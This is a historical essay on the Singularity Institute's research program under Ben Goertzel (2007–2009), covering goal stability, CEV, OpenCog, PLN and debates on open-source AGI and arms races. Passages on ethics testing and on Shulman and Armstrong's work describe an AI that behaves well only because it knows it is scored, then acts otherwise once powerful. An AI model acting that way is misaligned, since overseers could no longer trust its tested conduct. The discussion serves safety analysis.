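# The Singularity Institute's research program under Ben Goertzel, 2007–2009

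## The Institute in 2007 and its written research program

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) is a US nonprofit that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded it in July 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. In the late 2000s, when the AI developer Ben Goertzel was its Director of Research, its website described a broad research program with two aims that later diverged: building a general AI and making sure it would be safe.

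Both aims are nearly as old as the Institute. MIRI now describes the founding goal as speeding up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and says Yudkowsky realized between 2000 and 2003 that such an AI might not share human values. In the spring of 2001, Yudkowsky's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* gave the long-term purpose as designing, developing and teaching a "seed AI", a program that improves itself until it passes human ability. The announcement also said the Institute was studying Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for AI designed so that its goals stay beneficial to people even as it changes itself. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology, the mission on the Institute's tax forms from 2000 to 2006 was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

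Tyler Emerson became the Institute's executive director and second full-time employee in March 2004, according to a Wikipedia article that a blogger copied as *Yudkowsky* (2005). The Institute moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley in February 2005. Emerson's August 2007 conference announcement, *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (Emerson, 2007), listed Goertzel among the speakers as the Institute's director of research and the founder of the software company Novamente.

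Goertzel had a doctorate in mathematics from Temple University and had earlier founded Webmind, a "thinking-machine company" with more than 120 employees, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel*. At Novamente he was already building an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to learn and solve problems across most domains, as people can. In an October 2007 interview, *Ben Goertzel* (Nason, 2007), he said that Novamente cared about ethics but put building the AGI first, while the Institute focused on the broader ethical questions. He also thought that researchers could bring about a Singularity, the point at which smarter-than-human minds push technology beyond people's ability to take part, by 2020 if they concentrated on it, a timetable that left little room to put off safety work until the engineering was done.

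Two more of Yudkowsky's concerns shaped the program. The first was a hard takeoff, in which an AI of roughly human level improves itself and very quickly becomes far more intelligent. A takeoff that fast would leave no time to correct a badly chosen goal. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that this was likely, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects his and Yudkowsky's arguments. The second concern was what the AI's goal should be. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the idea that an AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought better, where those wishes agree.

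### The page and its date

The fullest statement of the plan is the Singularity Institute's *Research Areas* (2011), a page from its website that survives in a copy a blogger posted on April 7, 2011. The copy is probably complete, because the blogger reposted Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute* (2011) the same day with its navigation links and footnote marks still in place.

The copy shows the page as it stood in 2011, but the text is older and was most likely written in 2007, the year Goertzel became director of research. The latest research it dates is from 2006, so it was written no earlier than that. The best evidence for the latest possible date is that the page never mentions OpenCog, the open-source AGI framework that the Institute went on to fund, although it has a long section on open-source tools and names Novamente. In October 2007 Goertzel told Nason that OpenCog was under consideration.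 The project's news list, in OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project*, has an entry for the Institute's funding under January 2008, and Emerson (2008), in *February 2008 Update*, announced it to supporters on February 28. The program would probably have mentioned the Institute's largest software project if it had existed, which suggests a date before February 2008, and quite possibly before January. This omission is not conclusive, however, and the copy includes any edits made before 2011.

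### Eight areas, two phases

The Institute sorted its plans into theory, tools, and the design of systems, with eight numbered areas across the three.

| Area | Part | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mathematical theory of general intelligence | Theory | Formal definitions of intelligence and of Friendly AI; stability of goals; decision theory for self-modifying systems |
| 2. Interdisciplinary theory of AGI | Theory | A common vocabulary for AGI designs; a developmental psychology for "baby" AGIs |
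| 3. AGI ethical issues | Theory | A mathematical version of CEV; a formal account of good outcomes; game theory for safe deployment |
| 4. Customized open-source projects | Tools | The AGISim simulated world, the Lojban language, the Mizar mathematics library |
| 5. Safe software infrastructure | Tools | Programming languages and operating systems with proofs of correctness |
| 6. AGI evaluation | Tools | Tests of intelligence and tests of ethics |
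| 7. AGI design | Systems | Comparison of existing designs |
| 8. Cognitive technologies | Systems | Probabilistic reasoning, program learning and self-modification |

Almost everything in the table belongs to Phase I, in which the Institute's staff would compare and formalize existing AGI designs to learn their strengths and weaknesses before drawing up new ones. The Institute reserved the engineering of an AGI for Phase II. But under Area 8, it would also write components "important to any AGI" during Phase I, so some construction would start before the comparison was finished. The page gave no dates, budgets or staff for either phase.

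The two aims had different intellectual backgrounds. Goal stability and CEV are Yudkowsky's subjects, while much of the rest is close to Goertzel's own work. In the interview with Nason, Goertzel named three algorithms at the core of Novamente: a system of probabilistic logic, a program-learning method called MOSES, and a scheme for dividing up the machine's attention. Area 8 covers the first by name and cites the research of Moshe Looks, whose doctoral thesis was the origin of MOSES. The plan in area 2 to teach an infant AGI in stages, modeled on Jean Piaget's theory of child development, also builds on a paper by Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj. None of this was improper, and Goertzel knew these methods best, but the supposedly neutral comparison of AGI designs in area 7 would have run alongside tool-building that already favored one of the candidates.

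### Keeping a goal through a rewrite

Suppose an AGI can rewrite its own code. Under what conditions will its goals be the same afterwards?

There is a well-known reason to think that a self-modifying AI will keep its goals. An AI with goal G judges every proposed change by how well it serves G. A future version with some other goal would stop working for G, so the AI rejects any change that would produce one. Contributors to the Alignment Forum conclude, in an entry on seed AI, that a system with a friendly goal and enough skill at prediction would remain safe indefinitely. Yudkowsky similarly argues that minds advanced enough to modify themselves precisely will tend to preserve their original motivations.

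The Singularity Institute did not think this settled the matter. It wrote that making goal preservation one of an AGI's top-level goals "is clearly not enough to guarantee invariance", and that nobody had seriously investigated what else would be needed.

For example, a program that runs a warehouse might have a first goal of keeping fragile parcels from breaking and a second goal of never altering the first. It decides to replace its slow module for recognizing parcels with a faster one. It compares its goals before and after the change, finds them identical, and goes ahead. But the new module counts a parcel as fragile only if it has a red label, because nearly all the fragile parcels in the test data had one. The program then starts handling unlabeled glass roughly. It tried to preserve its goal, but it did not foresee that changing another part of its code would alter what the goal referred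 to.

Small risks also add up. If each rewrite has an independent chance *p* of changing the goal unnoticed, the chance that the goal survives *n* rewrites is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in a thousand, the goal has only about a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand rewrites. The rule against changing goals is itself code, so an unnoticed error in it would leave later rewrites unguarded.

None of this refutes the argument for stability, which holds only if the AI accurately predicts the effects of its changes. The dispute is about whether a young AGI, with much still to improve and only modest powers of prediction, would meet that condition in time. Yudkowsky seems to have seen the same gap, since his stated medium-term project was a formal theory of how a mind could modify itself precisely, including the part that does the modifying.

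In 2006 the AI researcher Shane Legg tried and failed to prove that algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of a thing by the length of the shortest program that produces it, limits anyone's ability to guarantee ethical behavior from future AIs. To its credit, the Singularity Institute still listed this line of research as promising, even though a successful proof would have undermined much of the rest of area 1. Legg's failure does not prove that guarantees are possible. Any theorem about an AI's ethics would also first need a formal definition of ethical behavior, which the Institute considered a hard research problem in itself.

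### Decisions about one's own source code

Standard decision theory tells an agent to work out, for each action *a*, the expected utility

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P is how probable the agent thinks each outcome is if it takes the action, and U is how much the agent values it. The agent then takes the action with the highest total. According to the Singularity Institute, this theory has little to tell us about software that regularly decides to change its own code in radical ways.

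The formula allows a program to rewrite itself, because "replace myself with program B" can be one of the actions it considers. Suppose the present program can produce 10 units of value by carrying on unchanged. It expects B to produce 15 if B shares its values and nothing otherwise. If *q* is the probability that B shares them, the rewrite has an expected value of 15*q*, so the program should go ahead when *q* is above two thirds.

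The arithmetic is trivial, but *q* is hard to estimate because it is a probability about the choices of a program that has never run. If B is an improvement, it will find options that its predecessor cannot. B may also use a different P or a different rule for choosing, and it will be able to rewrite itself in turn, so the estimate must also cover B's successors. The usual decision theory assumes that the chooser stays the same from one decision to the next. The Institute wanted a "reflective" decision theory without this assumption, both to understand the dangers of self-modifying AGI and to find ways of keeping it safe over the long term.

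The request had some practical urgency because developers had already started work on self-improving AI. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, presented at the Institute's own conference in September 2007, Omohundro (2007) defined such an AI as a system that understands its own behavior and can change itself for the better, and said that his company, Self-Aware Systems, was working on one. The program page mentions Self-Aware Systems and Novamente as two companies whose designs already used probabilistic reasoning to model and modify their own code, although no general theory of such algorithms existed.

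### When a population has a common will

Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) was to define the goal that this mathematical work was meant to protect. The Singularity Institute found the idea fascinating but noted that Yudkowsky had presented it only informally. It wanted a mathematical version and, in particular, wanted to know the conditions under which a given population has a CEV.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) might not exist, which is easy to overlook because the phrase sounds like the name of something that already does. Majority vote, the simplest way of combining wishes, can fail to produce a group ranking. Suppose three people rank options A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group has no consistent ranking even though each person does. CEV is not majority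 vote, but any formal version of it needs a rule for combining many wills into one and a demonstration that the rule gives an answer.

CEV adds extrapolation, which could help resolve some disagreements. If two villagers disagree about a dam because one believes it will flood the valley, giving both the correct engineering facts settles the matter. If they disagree because one values the wild river and the other values cheap power, more facts may not resolve the disagreement and may even widen it. The Institute suspected that whether a population has a CEV depends on how far people's beliefs or states of mind cohere or diverge. The proposal is strongest if most human disagreement comes from disputed facts and poor reasoning. If much of it comes from differences in values, CEV covers only the part where people agree, and an AI built on it would have no guidance about the rest.

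Area 3 also included another approach to the same aim. The Institute planned to draw on positive psychology, the study of what makes people happy, and on political philosophy's accounts of the good society, and to put their findings into a form usable in an AI's goals. The two approaches could conflict, because people who knew more might still not want what psychologists find makes them happy. The page gives no rule for resolving such conflicts.

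### Ethics tests in a simulated world

Testing was the more practical side of the program. Legg and Marcus Hutter had published a formal definition of intelligence in 2006. It defines an agent's intelligence as a weighted sum of its expected rewards across all computable environments. An environment that takes a program of length K to describe gets the weight 2 to the power −K, so simpler environments count for more. The definition is elegant, but nobody can apply it directly, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no algorithm can calculate K in general. The Singularity Institute called the work excellent and wanted to connect it with practical tests. It saw little value in the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, because an AGI need not imitate people and the test doesn't measure gradual progress.

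Its alternative was AGISim, an open-source 3D simulated world then in alpha release. An AGI would control a body there and take on standard tasks, such as playing tag or copying a block structure. In a second kind of test, the AGI would watch short films made in AGISim and answer simple English-language questions about them.

The ethics tests would use the same world. Testers would place the AGI in situations where it had to deal with other agents, and use a rubric of scenarios to judge how ethically sensitive its behavior was. The page gives no example, but one might be a scenario in which the AGI can finish its block tower sooner by taking blocks from another agent who is still building. The Institute wanted such testing to begin soon and become a normal part of assessing any new AGI design.

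The page acknowledged that good results would not absolutely guarantee safety, and claimed only that the tests would be far more rigorous than anything then available. That claim seems fair for an infant AGI, but it gets weaker as the AGI gets cleverer, because the tests measure conduct and not the goals behind it. An AGI that doesn't take another builder's blocks may care about that builder, or may have worked out that it is being scored. Once it can tell the playground from the outside world, its good behavior in the playground is poor evidence of how it will behave outside. The page does not address this problem. Its plans for goal stability, which concern what is inside the machine, would have had to.

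### Languages, libraries and proofs

The remaining tools were meant for all AGI developers, who the Institute complained were each wasting time building their own. Lojban is a constructed language with a few hundred speakers and a grammar based on predicate logic. A parser for it already existed, and if it had been modified to output logical expressions, people could have given an early AGI instructions, including ethical ones, with much less ambiguity than in English. Mizar is a library of formal mathematics in a format that was hard for theorem-proving programs to use. The Institute estimated that one qualified person could translate it into KIF, a standard logical notation, in six months, the only time estimate on the page. It hoped that an AI with a good grasp of mathematics would be a step towards one that understands the algorithms in its own code.

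In Area 5, which was far more ambitious, the Institute wanted a programming language that allowed proofs of correctness and still ran fast enough for AGI. A proof that an AGI's design is safe is of little use if the software does not match the design. The Institute wrote that no existing language did both. The next step would be an operating system with the same kind of proof, perhaps starting with a version of Unix.

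The Institute had a discouraging earlier experience with Flare, a programming language it launched in July 2001 with seed AI in mind. According to the Wikipedia article in *Yudkowsky*, staff shelved Flare within a year because they had decided that inventing a new language for the problem only showed how little they understood its theoretical foundations. Timelines dates the official cancellation to 2003. The later program planned a more modest role for the Institute, which would supply designs and solve conceptual problems while outside partners helped with the engineering and testing.

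### Where the Institute proposed to begin

Eight areas were too many for a small nonprofit to start on at once, and in 2007 the Institute published a much shorter list on its blog. KurzweilAI's *Singularity Institute Blog Launched* (2007) had reported the blog's launch that May. Long extracts from the list survive in a later post on the forum LessWrong, *SIAI's Short-Term Research Program*. The program had a practical half and a theoretical half, both about self-modification.

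For the practical half, the Institute chose MOSES, which learns computer programs by trying out many candidates, building a probability model of what the best ones have in common, and using the model to generate the next batch. The Institute planned to apply MOSES to itself so that it would improve its own method of learning. It expected the result to fall far short of human-level intelligence at first, but to be a real example of self-modifying software that researchers could study. According to the main program page, MOSES could so far learn only relatively simple programs and needed to be extended to ones that use recursion.

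The theoretical half was the mathematics for analyzing advanced self-improving AI, which largely overlaps with the questions about goals and decisions in area 1. The Institute hoped that progress on both halves would attract other researchers, since no scientific field yet existed for studying safe self-improving systems. To start, it was seeking money to hire two research fellows.

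## OpenCog, the AI project the Institute funded

OpenCog, an open-source framework for AGI, turned part of the written research program into software. In January 2008 the Institute began paying two programmers to work on it. Gustavo Gama, a systems engineer, worked full-time, and Joel Pitt, an AI developer and PhD candidate, worked part-time.

OpenCog's starting code came from Novamente, which opened large parts of its AI system to the public under the OpenCog name in 2008. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) traces the system's design back to Goertzel's earlier company Webmind, which tried to run an AI as a large number of pattern-recognizing agents spread across the internet. The computers of the late 1990s could not handle this. At Novamente, Goertzel's team instead kept all the knowledge in one store and had different algorithms take turns working on it.

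Goertzel led the project and managed it with David Hart, the Institute's Director of Open Source Projects, who also ran a company called Atlantis Blue. The Institute was paying to develop code from Novamente, its research director's own firm, although Novamente also supplied staff and gave up exclusive use of whatever it released. It is unclear how much the Institute paid. OpenCog's sponsor list describes the Institute as a founding sponsor and major contributor of funding, and Emerson told supporters about the two hires, but neither gave a sum.

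### How the software worked

The developers called the shared store the AtomSpace. It consists of nodes, which stand for things or concepts such as "gull" and "bird", and links, which stand for relations such as "gulls are birds". A link can join more than two nodes. It can also point to another link, so the AtomSpace can store "Ann doubts that gulls are birds", in which the thing Ann doubts is itself a relation. Nodes and links are both called "Atoms", and each can carry numbers, for example a probability.

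A second program, the CogServer, runs the algorithms and schedules their turns. On its turn, an algorithm reads some Atoms, processes them and writes the results back to the AtomSpace, where the next algorithm can use them. Programmers can therefore add a new algorithm as a plug-in without rewriting the others.

If someone types "Gulls are birds", RelEx, a separate program for processing English, works out the grammatical relations in the sentence, and other code stores the result as a link in the AtomSpace. Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), the reasoning system, finds that link and an older one for "birds fly", and adds a link for "gulls fly" with an estimate of how often it is true. MOSES, the program learner that the Institute had already chosen for its short-term research, might evolve a small program that recognizes gulls by their size and color, which the system could also keep in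 the AtomSpace.

OpenCog Prime, a full AGI design that was mainly Goertzel's, supplied the theory of how to achieve general intelligence that the framework itself lacked. It was meant to run on the framework and had its own roadmap. Other researchers were free to ignore it, and Emerson promised that the project would welcome rival architectures after version 1.0. Prime's designers hoped its algorithms would help each other. When the system got stuck on a problem in one form, such as a chain of logic, it could translate the problem into another form and try a different kind of learning. Goertzel (2012) later argued in *CogPrime Overview* that a completed system would reach human-level general intelligence after a modest amount of experience in a rich enough world. He described the argument as qualitative, and there was no completed system to test it on.

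The written program had left AGI engineering to Phase II. The OpenCog framework fits reasonably well into Phase I, which allowed for components such as probabilistic logic and program learning. OpenCog Prime, a single complete design by the research director with a plan for building it, is much harder to fit in, because the Institute was supposed to compare existing designs before drawing up new ones.

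### One deduction in PLN

In ordinary logic, if every A is a B and every B is a C, then every A is a C. PLN deals with the more common case where the premises are only mostly true. Each premise has a strength: sAB is the fraction of As that are Bs, and sBC is the fraction of Bs that are Cs. Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Logic Networks*, give the strength of the conclusion as

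sAC = sAB·sBC + (1 − sAB)(sC − sB·sBC)/(1 − sB),

where sB and sC are the fractions of everything under consideration that are Bs and Cs.

On a hypothetical island with 1,000 animals, 200 are birds (sB = 0.2) and 300 can fly (sC = 0.3). Ninety percent of the birds can fly (sBC = 0.9), so 180 of the fliers are birds and the other 120 are bats and insects. Eighty percent of the animals that live on the cliffs are birds (sAB = 0.8). What fraction of the cliff animals can fly?

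The first term covers the cliff birds and equals 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The second covers the 20 percent of cliff animals that are not birds. On the whole island, 120 of the 800 non-birds fly, a rate of 0.15, so the second term equals 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. The estimate is 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75.

This assumes that cliff birds fly as often as other birds, and that cliff animals that aren't birds fly as often as other non-birds. In probability terms, A and C are independent both inside B and outside it. Without that assumption, the premises give only a range, so if 100 animals live on the cliffs, between 60 and 100 of them might fly. The number is 60 if all 20 of the island's flightless birds live there and none of the bats or insects do.

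Goertzel and his colleagues acknowledge this in the PLN book. With both premises at 0.5, they construct one case in which every A is a C and another in which no A is. They defend the formula on the grounds that it gives the average over all possible sets A, B and C that fit the known sizes, if each possibility is equally likely. They prove this as a theorem, and the independence follows from the averaging rather than from a separate assumption. This is a good defense if nothing else is known. But the categories people use are not random sets, and living on a cliff may well be related to being able to fly. Goertzel and his colleagues concede that an unknown dependency of this kind will make the result inaccurate, and they call the problem unavoidable.

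The inputs also have to be consistent. The formula doesn't include the size of A, but 80 percent of the cliff animals must be among the island's 200 birds, so there can be at most 250 cliff animals. A system that gathered its figures from different places could easily break such a limit without any single figure looking wrong. PLN allows premises from different sources, so the gulls that one person identified as birds need not be the birds that another person saw flying.

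Another weakness is that the second term needs sB and sC, which depend on the context. Goertzel (2024) notes in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* that "cat" is more probable than "hydrogen atom" in everyday life but less probable in cosmic physics, and that a system will have to infer most of these probabilities. He considers the independence assumption crude, arguably cruder than treating concepts as round regions in a space of features. That alternative gives sAB·sBC/min(1, sAB + sBC), or 0.72 for the cliff animals. The two answers are close here, but a system that chains many deductions feeds each estimate into the next.

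PLN therefore keeps a second number, confidence, for how much evidence supports a strength, and lowers it when the inputs to a deduction are uncertain. Goertzel's team wanted inference that could handle billions of premises, and the approach appealed to them because evaluating a short formula takes almost no time. In 2008 they described PLN's practical use as still at an early stage.

### What the developers finished in 2008

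In late March and April 2008, the code built successfully only some of the time, according to automated build reports in the mailing list archive (OpenCog, 2008). All the reports from the first week of May show successful builds. In mid-May, the developers were still preparing to move the code to a public repository.

Much of the year's extra labor came through Google's Summer of Code, which pays students to write open-source software. The program funded eleven students to work with mentors from OpenCog and OpenBiomind, a related toolkit for analyzing biological data. *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008), a report on the Google Open Source Blog by a member of the project, describes four of the students' projects.

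The author was most impressed by Filip Maric's new parser. RelEx used an existing program, the link parser, to find the grammatical structure of English sentences. Maric replaced its core algorithm with a Boolean satisfiability solver. This kind of parser treats each possible connection between two words as a statement that is either true or false, and the solver looks for a combination that breaks no rules of grammar. The new parser found the best parses faster than the old one, though in November it still needed a couple of months' work.

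Cesar Maracondes worked with Pitt on moving PLN from its proprietary code to OpenCog. They made a lot of progress and settled a number of design problems, but the report does not say the port was finished. This project mattered most to the AGI plan because PLN was to do the reasoning. The other two projects were part of OpenBiomind. One was a graphical interface for biologists who disliked typing commands, and the other was a new machine-learning technique that seemed to do well on real data. Both may have been useful to biologists, but they did little for AGI.

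In October about 30 people attended a developer meeting at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California. OpenCog credited the turnout partly to interest from the Singularity Summit, the Institute's annual conference. Weekly online tutorials on OpenCog Prime ran into February 2009. By then the project had some working parts and a small community, but no version 1.0. A software listing, *OpenCog* (2009), still described it as "pre-1.0" on January 11.

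### The argument for building it in the open

The Institute knew that releasing an AGI project as open source was an odd choice for a safety organization. In the February 2008 announcement, Emerson wrote that the ethics of open-source AGI deserved serious analysis and that the Institute's staff and colleagues were heavily involved in that analysis. He added that OpenCog's early versions would fall "extremely short of AGI", so even if the project was very successful, it would not face the deeper ethical problems in practice until later.

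This was clearly right about the software of 2008, since a better parser and a partly moved logic engine were no threat to anybody. As a policy it was weak, because it gave no way to tell when "later" had come. Publishing code is also hard to undo. If the fifth version alarmed the developers, they could withhold it, but everyone would still have the fourth. The written program had called for ethics tests to begin soon, and OpenCog's long-term goal included tools and protocols for AGI safety, but none of the components the project named in early 2009 was a safety tool or protocol.

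Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made a more positive case for open design in *Open Source AI*. He presented it in March 2008 at a workshop after the first Conference on Artificial General Intelligence, where Hart and Goertzel also presented OpenCog, according to the program of AGI-08 (2008). Hibbard worried about both a superhuman AI and the people who would control it. He argued that its designers and funders would in effect be acting for all of humanity, whether they liked it or not, and would be intensely tempted to act for themselves. The usual remedy for corrupt agents is to let the people they represent see what they are doing, which he argued requires an open design in the case of AI.

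Hibbard's second argument was that outsiders could help catch mistakes. Yudkowsky hoped to prove that an AI would stay friendly as it changed. Hibbard doubted that this was possible, because an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world, and Legg had argued that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve there. A proof could still show that a program keeps its goals as long as the hardware works as specified, which would be useful even though it guarantees nothing about the outside world. But Hibbard's conclusion doesn't depend on whether a proof is possible. Without one, he wanted as many intelligent people as possible looking for flaws, and if there was one, he wanted outsiders to be able to check it for errors and check whether the software satisfied its conditions.

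OpenCog did practice some of this openness. Hart (2008), in *OpenCog Planet Blog, GSoC post, new lists, daily reports to opencog-dev*, told the developers that Goertzel had agreed to copy daily progress reports to a public mailing list. But people can have access to code without inspecting it, and thirty people at a meeting, most of them presumably there to build the system, are not the many minds Hibbard meant.

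The opposing worry is that open code also reaches careless and malicious people, which matters more as the code becomes more capable. Emerson acknowledged such risks in the same announcement. Hibbard answered that competent and well-meaning developers would have to build capable AIs first, and that their AIs would then stop the harmful ones. He expected liberal democracies to be first, given a broad public movement and governments with far greater technological resources than anyone else. He also expected there to be enough time, because progress would be gradual up to human level and an AI might then need years or even decades of learning before any explosive rise in intelligence.

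Almost everything here depends on that last prediction. If there are decades to spare, many reviewers can find the flaws and governments can respond. In a hard takeoff, whoever first gets a published design to work has the advantage, and that may be whoever skipped the most checks. Hibbard admitted that his evidence that openness brings out the best in people was anecdotal. It came from his own experience with open-source visualization software, a field in which a bad actor can do very little harm.

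He had a better reply to the comparison with nuclear weapons, whose details governments keep secret. An elite that uses nuclear weapons destroys wealth and loses legitimacy, so it has reasons to hold back, whereas an elite that keeps an AI to itself gains power by using it. Secrecy is therefore dangerous too, which arguments against open code tend to leave out. Hibbard was still campaigning against secret, large-scale AI projects eight years later, in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

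Two of OpenCog's developers, Goertzel and Pitt (2012), eventually took a middle position in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. They thought it unlikely that anyone could guarantee a friendly AGI, but denied that the only alternatives were to hold AGI back or develop it recklessly. They looked for ways to make a friendly AGI more likely.

### After the Institute's support ended

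Work on OpenCog continued after the Institute's support ended, and much of the later work on its main code was for humanoid robots. The developers no longer maintain the repository for that code, and OpenCog's note there describes the contents as a laboratory for combining AI systems and "very far from" AGI. The software was also hard to use and scale up. Around 2020 some of the developers decided to rebuild it almost from scratch as OpenCog Hyperon, which keeps the AtomSpace and adds a programming language, MeTTa. MeTTa programs are stored in the AtomSpace as Atoms and can rewrite its contents, including their own code.

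In November 2025 the ASI Alliance, which includes Goertzel's SingularityNET, announced the first alpha version of Hyperon at a technology conference in Lisbon. According to IT Brief UK, the release includes improved versions of the AtomSpace and MeTTa. When Sandra (2025) asked on the project's forum whether the framework could run on the alliance's new blockchain test network, the first answer was "not yet".

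## Risk papers, conferences and visiting researchers

By Goertzel's account, other people directed most of the Institute's work besides OpenCog. Yudkowsky wrote about the dangers of AI, and Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Institute, recruited students and other volunteers to work on papers. The Institute also ran the yearly Singularity Summit.

### Two chapters on global risk

Yudkowsky contributed two chapters to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. He had drafted both by August 2006, before Goertzel became director of research.

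Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, argued that the greatest danger from AI is that people are too quick to think they understand it. One reason is that they predict other minds by imagining themselves in the same position. This works on humans because members of a species share the same complex machinery. If an adaptation needed ten genes and half the population carried each one, only one individual in 1,024 would have all ten, so complex machinery can evolve only when nearly everyone carries the genes for it. AIs don't share an inheritance like this, and Yudkowsky thought two of them might differ more than a human and a petunia.

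In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) described how this mistake could end in catastrophe. Researchers keep adding algorithms that work, without understanding how they act together, until the whole becomes intelligent, and they assume it will be friendly. Predicting the behavior of every possible program is mathematically impossible, but he thought researchers could choose a design whose behavior they could predict. Similarly, a civil engineer can't say whether an arbitrary structure will hold 30 tons, but can choose a bridge design for which the calculation is possible. He thanked Goertzel, among others, for comments on the draft. Yudkowsky's description of researchers adding algorithms would later fit OpenCog closely, although Goertzel had an untested theory of how its algorithms would work together.

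The other chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008), reviewed research on predictable errors of judgment. For example, people turn down flood insurance even at heavily subsidized prices, and those who live on flood plains seem to treat recent floods as the worst that can happen. Experience is an even poorer guide to human extinction, which nobody has lived through. Yudkowsky added that very large disasters seem to trigger a different way of thinking, in which someone who would never hurt a child says that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive.

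Much of this evidence concerns ordinary risks, so applying it to extinction is an extrapolation. It also doesn't show that people underestimate AI in particular. In one study that Yudkowsky cited, people's errors about the probability of different causes of death closely followed the selection of deaths reported in newspapers. The same tendency could lead people to overestimate a danger that is common in films and novels.

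### The debate with Hanson

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson debated hard takeoff on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky mainly argued that a single AI project could overtake the rest of the world combined, because each improvement the AI made to itself would make it better at finding the next. He saw a precedent in human evolution, where fairly modest changes to a primate brain gave one species control of the planet.

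Hanson mainly argued that the gains would spread across the whole economy. He accepted that AI could make the economy grow far faster, as farming and industry had done. But he thought that useful ability comes from many separate innovations, and that any one project would have to get most of them from others by trade or copying, so no project would stay far ahead for long.

The main question is what intelligence mostly consists of. If a few deep insights into design account for most of it, a small team could find them and pull ahead, but if it is mostly accumulated, detailed knowledge, a newcomer would have a lot of catching up to do. Neither man could measure this in 2008, and Yudkowsky still called it an open problem in a long paper years later.

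### From summer interns to Visiting Fellows

The Institute began a summer intern program in 2008 and the Visiting Fellows program in 2009, according to *SIAI* (2011), an outside review of the Institute's tax filings and activities by a prospective donor. In the summer of 2009, 15 readers of LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky's essays had helped launch that year, lived and worked in a big house in Santa Clara, California. One of them, a software developer from Sweden, spent five weeks there working on the Summit website, a forecasting tool and some papers.

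In December the Institute replaced the fixed summer session with rolling admission. *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (Salamon 2009) offered room and board, plus airfare for those who needed it, but no other stipend. Salamon wanted capable people who cared about rationality and about reducing existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The projects included decision theory, a popular book, videos, improvements to LessWrong's wiki, and papers meant to start academic literatures on questions such as takeoff speed.

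None of the projects Salamon listed was part of OpenCog. She said the theoretical work was on "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI", and she asked for people who could write non-AI software.

In early 2011, staff told Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell that the program cost about $15,000 a month and had almost paid for itself in donations. By then some participants received $1,500 a month as well as their keep, but Karnofsky's notes are inconsistent about how many, with all the Fellows in one sentence and only three people in the next. Staff described the program as mostly a way to bring interesting people to the Institute for a few months, so the number of papers it produced would understate its results.

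### Shulman on arms control

Carl Shulman, who had written guest posts for the Hanson debate that MIRI later included in its book, examined the politics of a fast takeoff. Some writers had called for regulation to slow AI down and allow more time for safety. Others replied that competition between countries would defeat such regulation, as shown by failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman 2009), which he presented at a European conference on computing and philosophy in July, considers where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails.

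Shulman and Armstrong (2011) developed the comparison in a later paper, beginning with the value of a lead. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the American lead did not settle the contest. By contrast, if an AI program made research 50 times faster, a country that started six months early would gain 25 years of ordinary progress before its rival began, perhaps enough to disarm a nuclear power safely.

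Shulman and Armstrong thought accidents were a second difference. A country that cuts corners on safety gets the whole benefit of winning but bears only part of the risk, because a disaster would threaten everyone. Competition therefore favors whichever country is most optimistic or careless about the danger. They also warned that an AI might appear benevolent in safety tests while it was weak and do great harm once it was powerful. The Institute's earlier plan to test an AGI's ethics in a simulated world had this weakness.

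Both differences give countries more reason to agree on controls than they had with nuclear weapons, but Shulman and Armstrong expected an agreement to be harder to enforce. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, specialized equipment, whereas they thought AI research needed only skilled people and computers. A country that cheated might also become too powerful to punish. They suggested that early AI systems could help by giving some powers enough of an advantage to enforce safety rules on everyone, but somebody would first have to win the race that the rules were supposed to prevent. Better surveillance is a less drastic possibility. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* cites Shulman's 2009 paper for the point that it would make secret projects easier to catch.

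The argument about military advantage depends heavily on Yudkowsky being right about takeoff. If Hanson was right and new methods spread quickly between projects, a project with a six-month lead would stay about six months ahead. The argument about accidents holds in both cases, as long as safety work slows a project down.

### De Blanc's theorem

Peter de Blanc, a mathematician at Temple University and a Visiting Fellow, found a case in which the standard rule of choosing the action with the highest expected value gives no answer. When there are infinitely many possible outcomes, the sum of each outcome's value times its probability may not converge.

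If an agent may receive 2, 4, 8 and so on units of value with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, which grows without limit. If the probabilities fall faster, as 2/3, 2/9, 2/27 and so on, the expected value is 4. An agent might therefore hope to avoid an infinite expected value by giving very low probabilities to extremely large payoffs.

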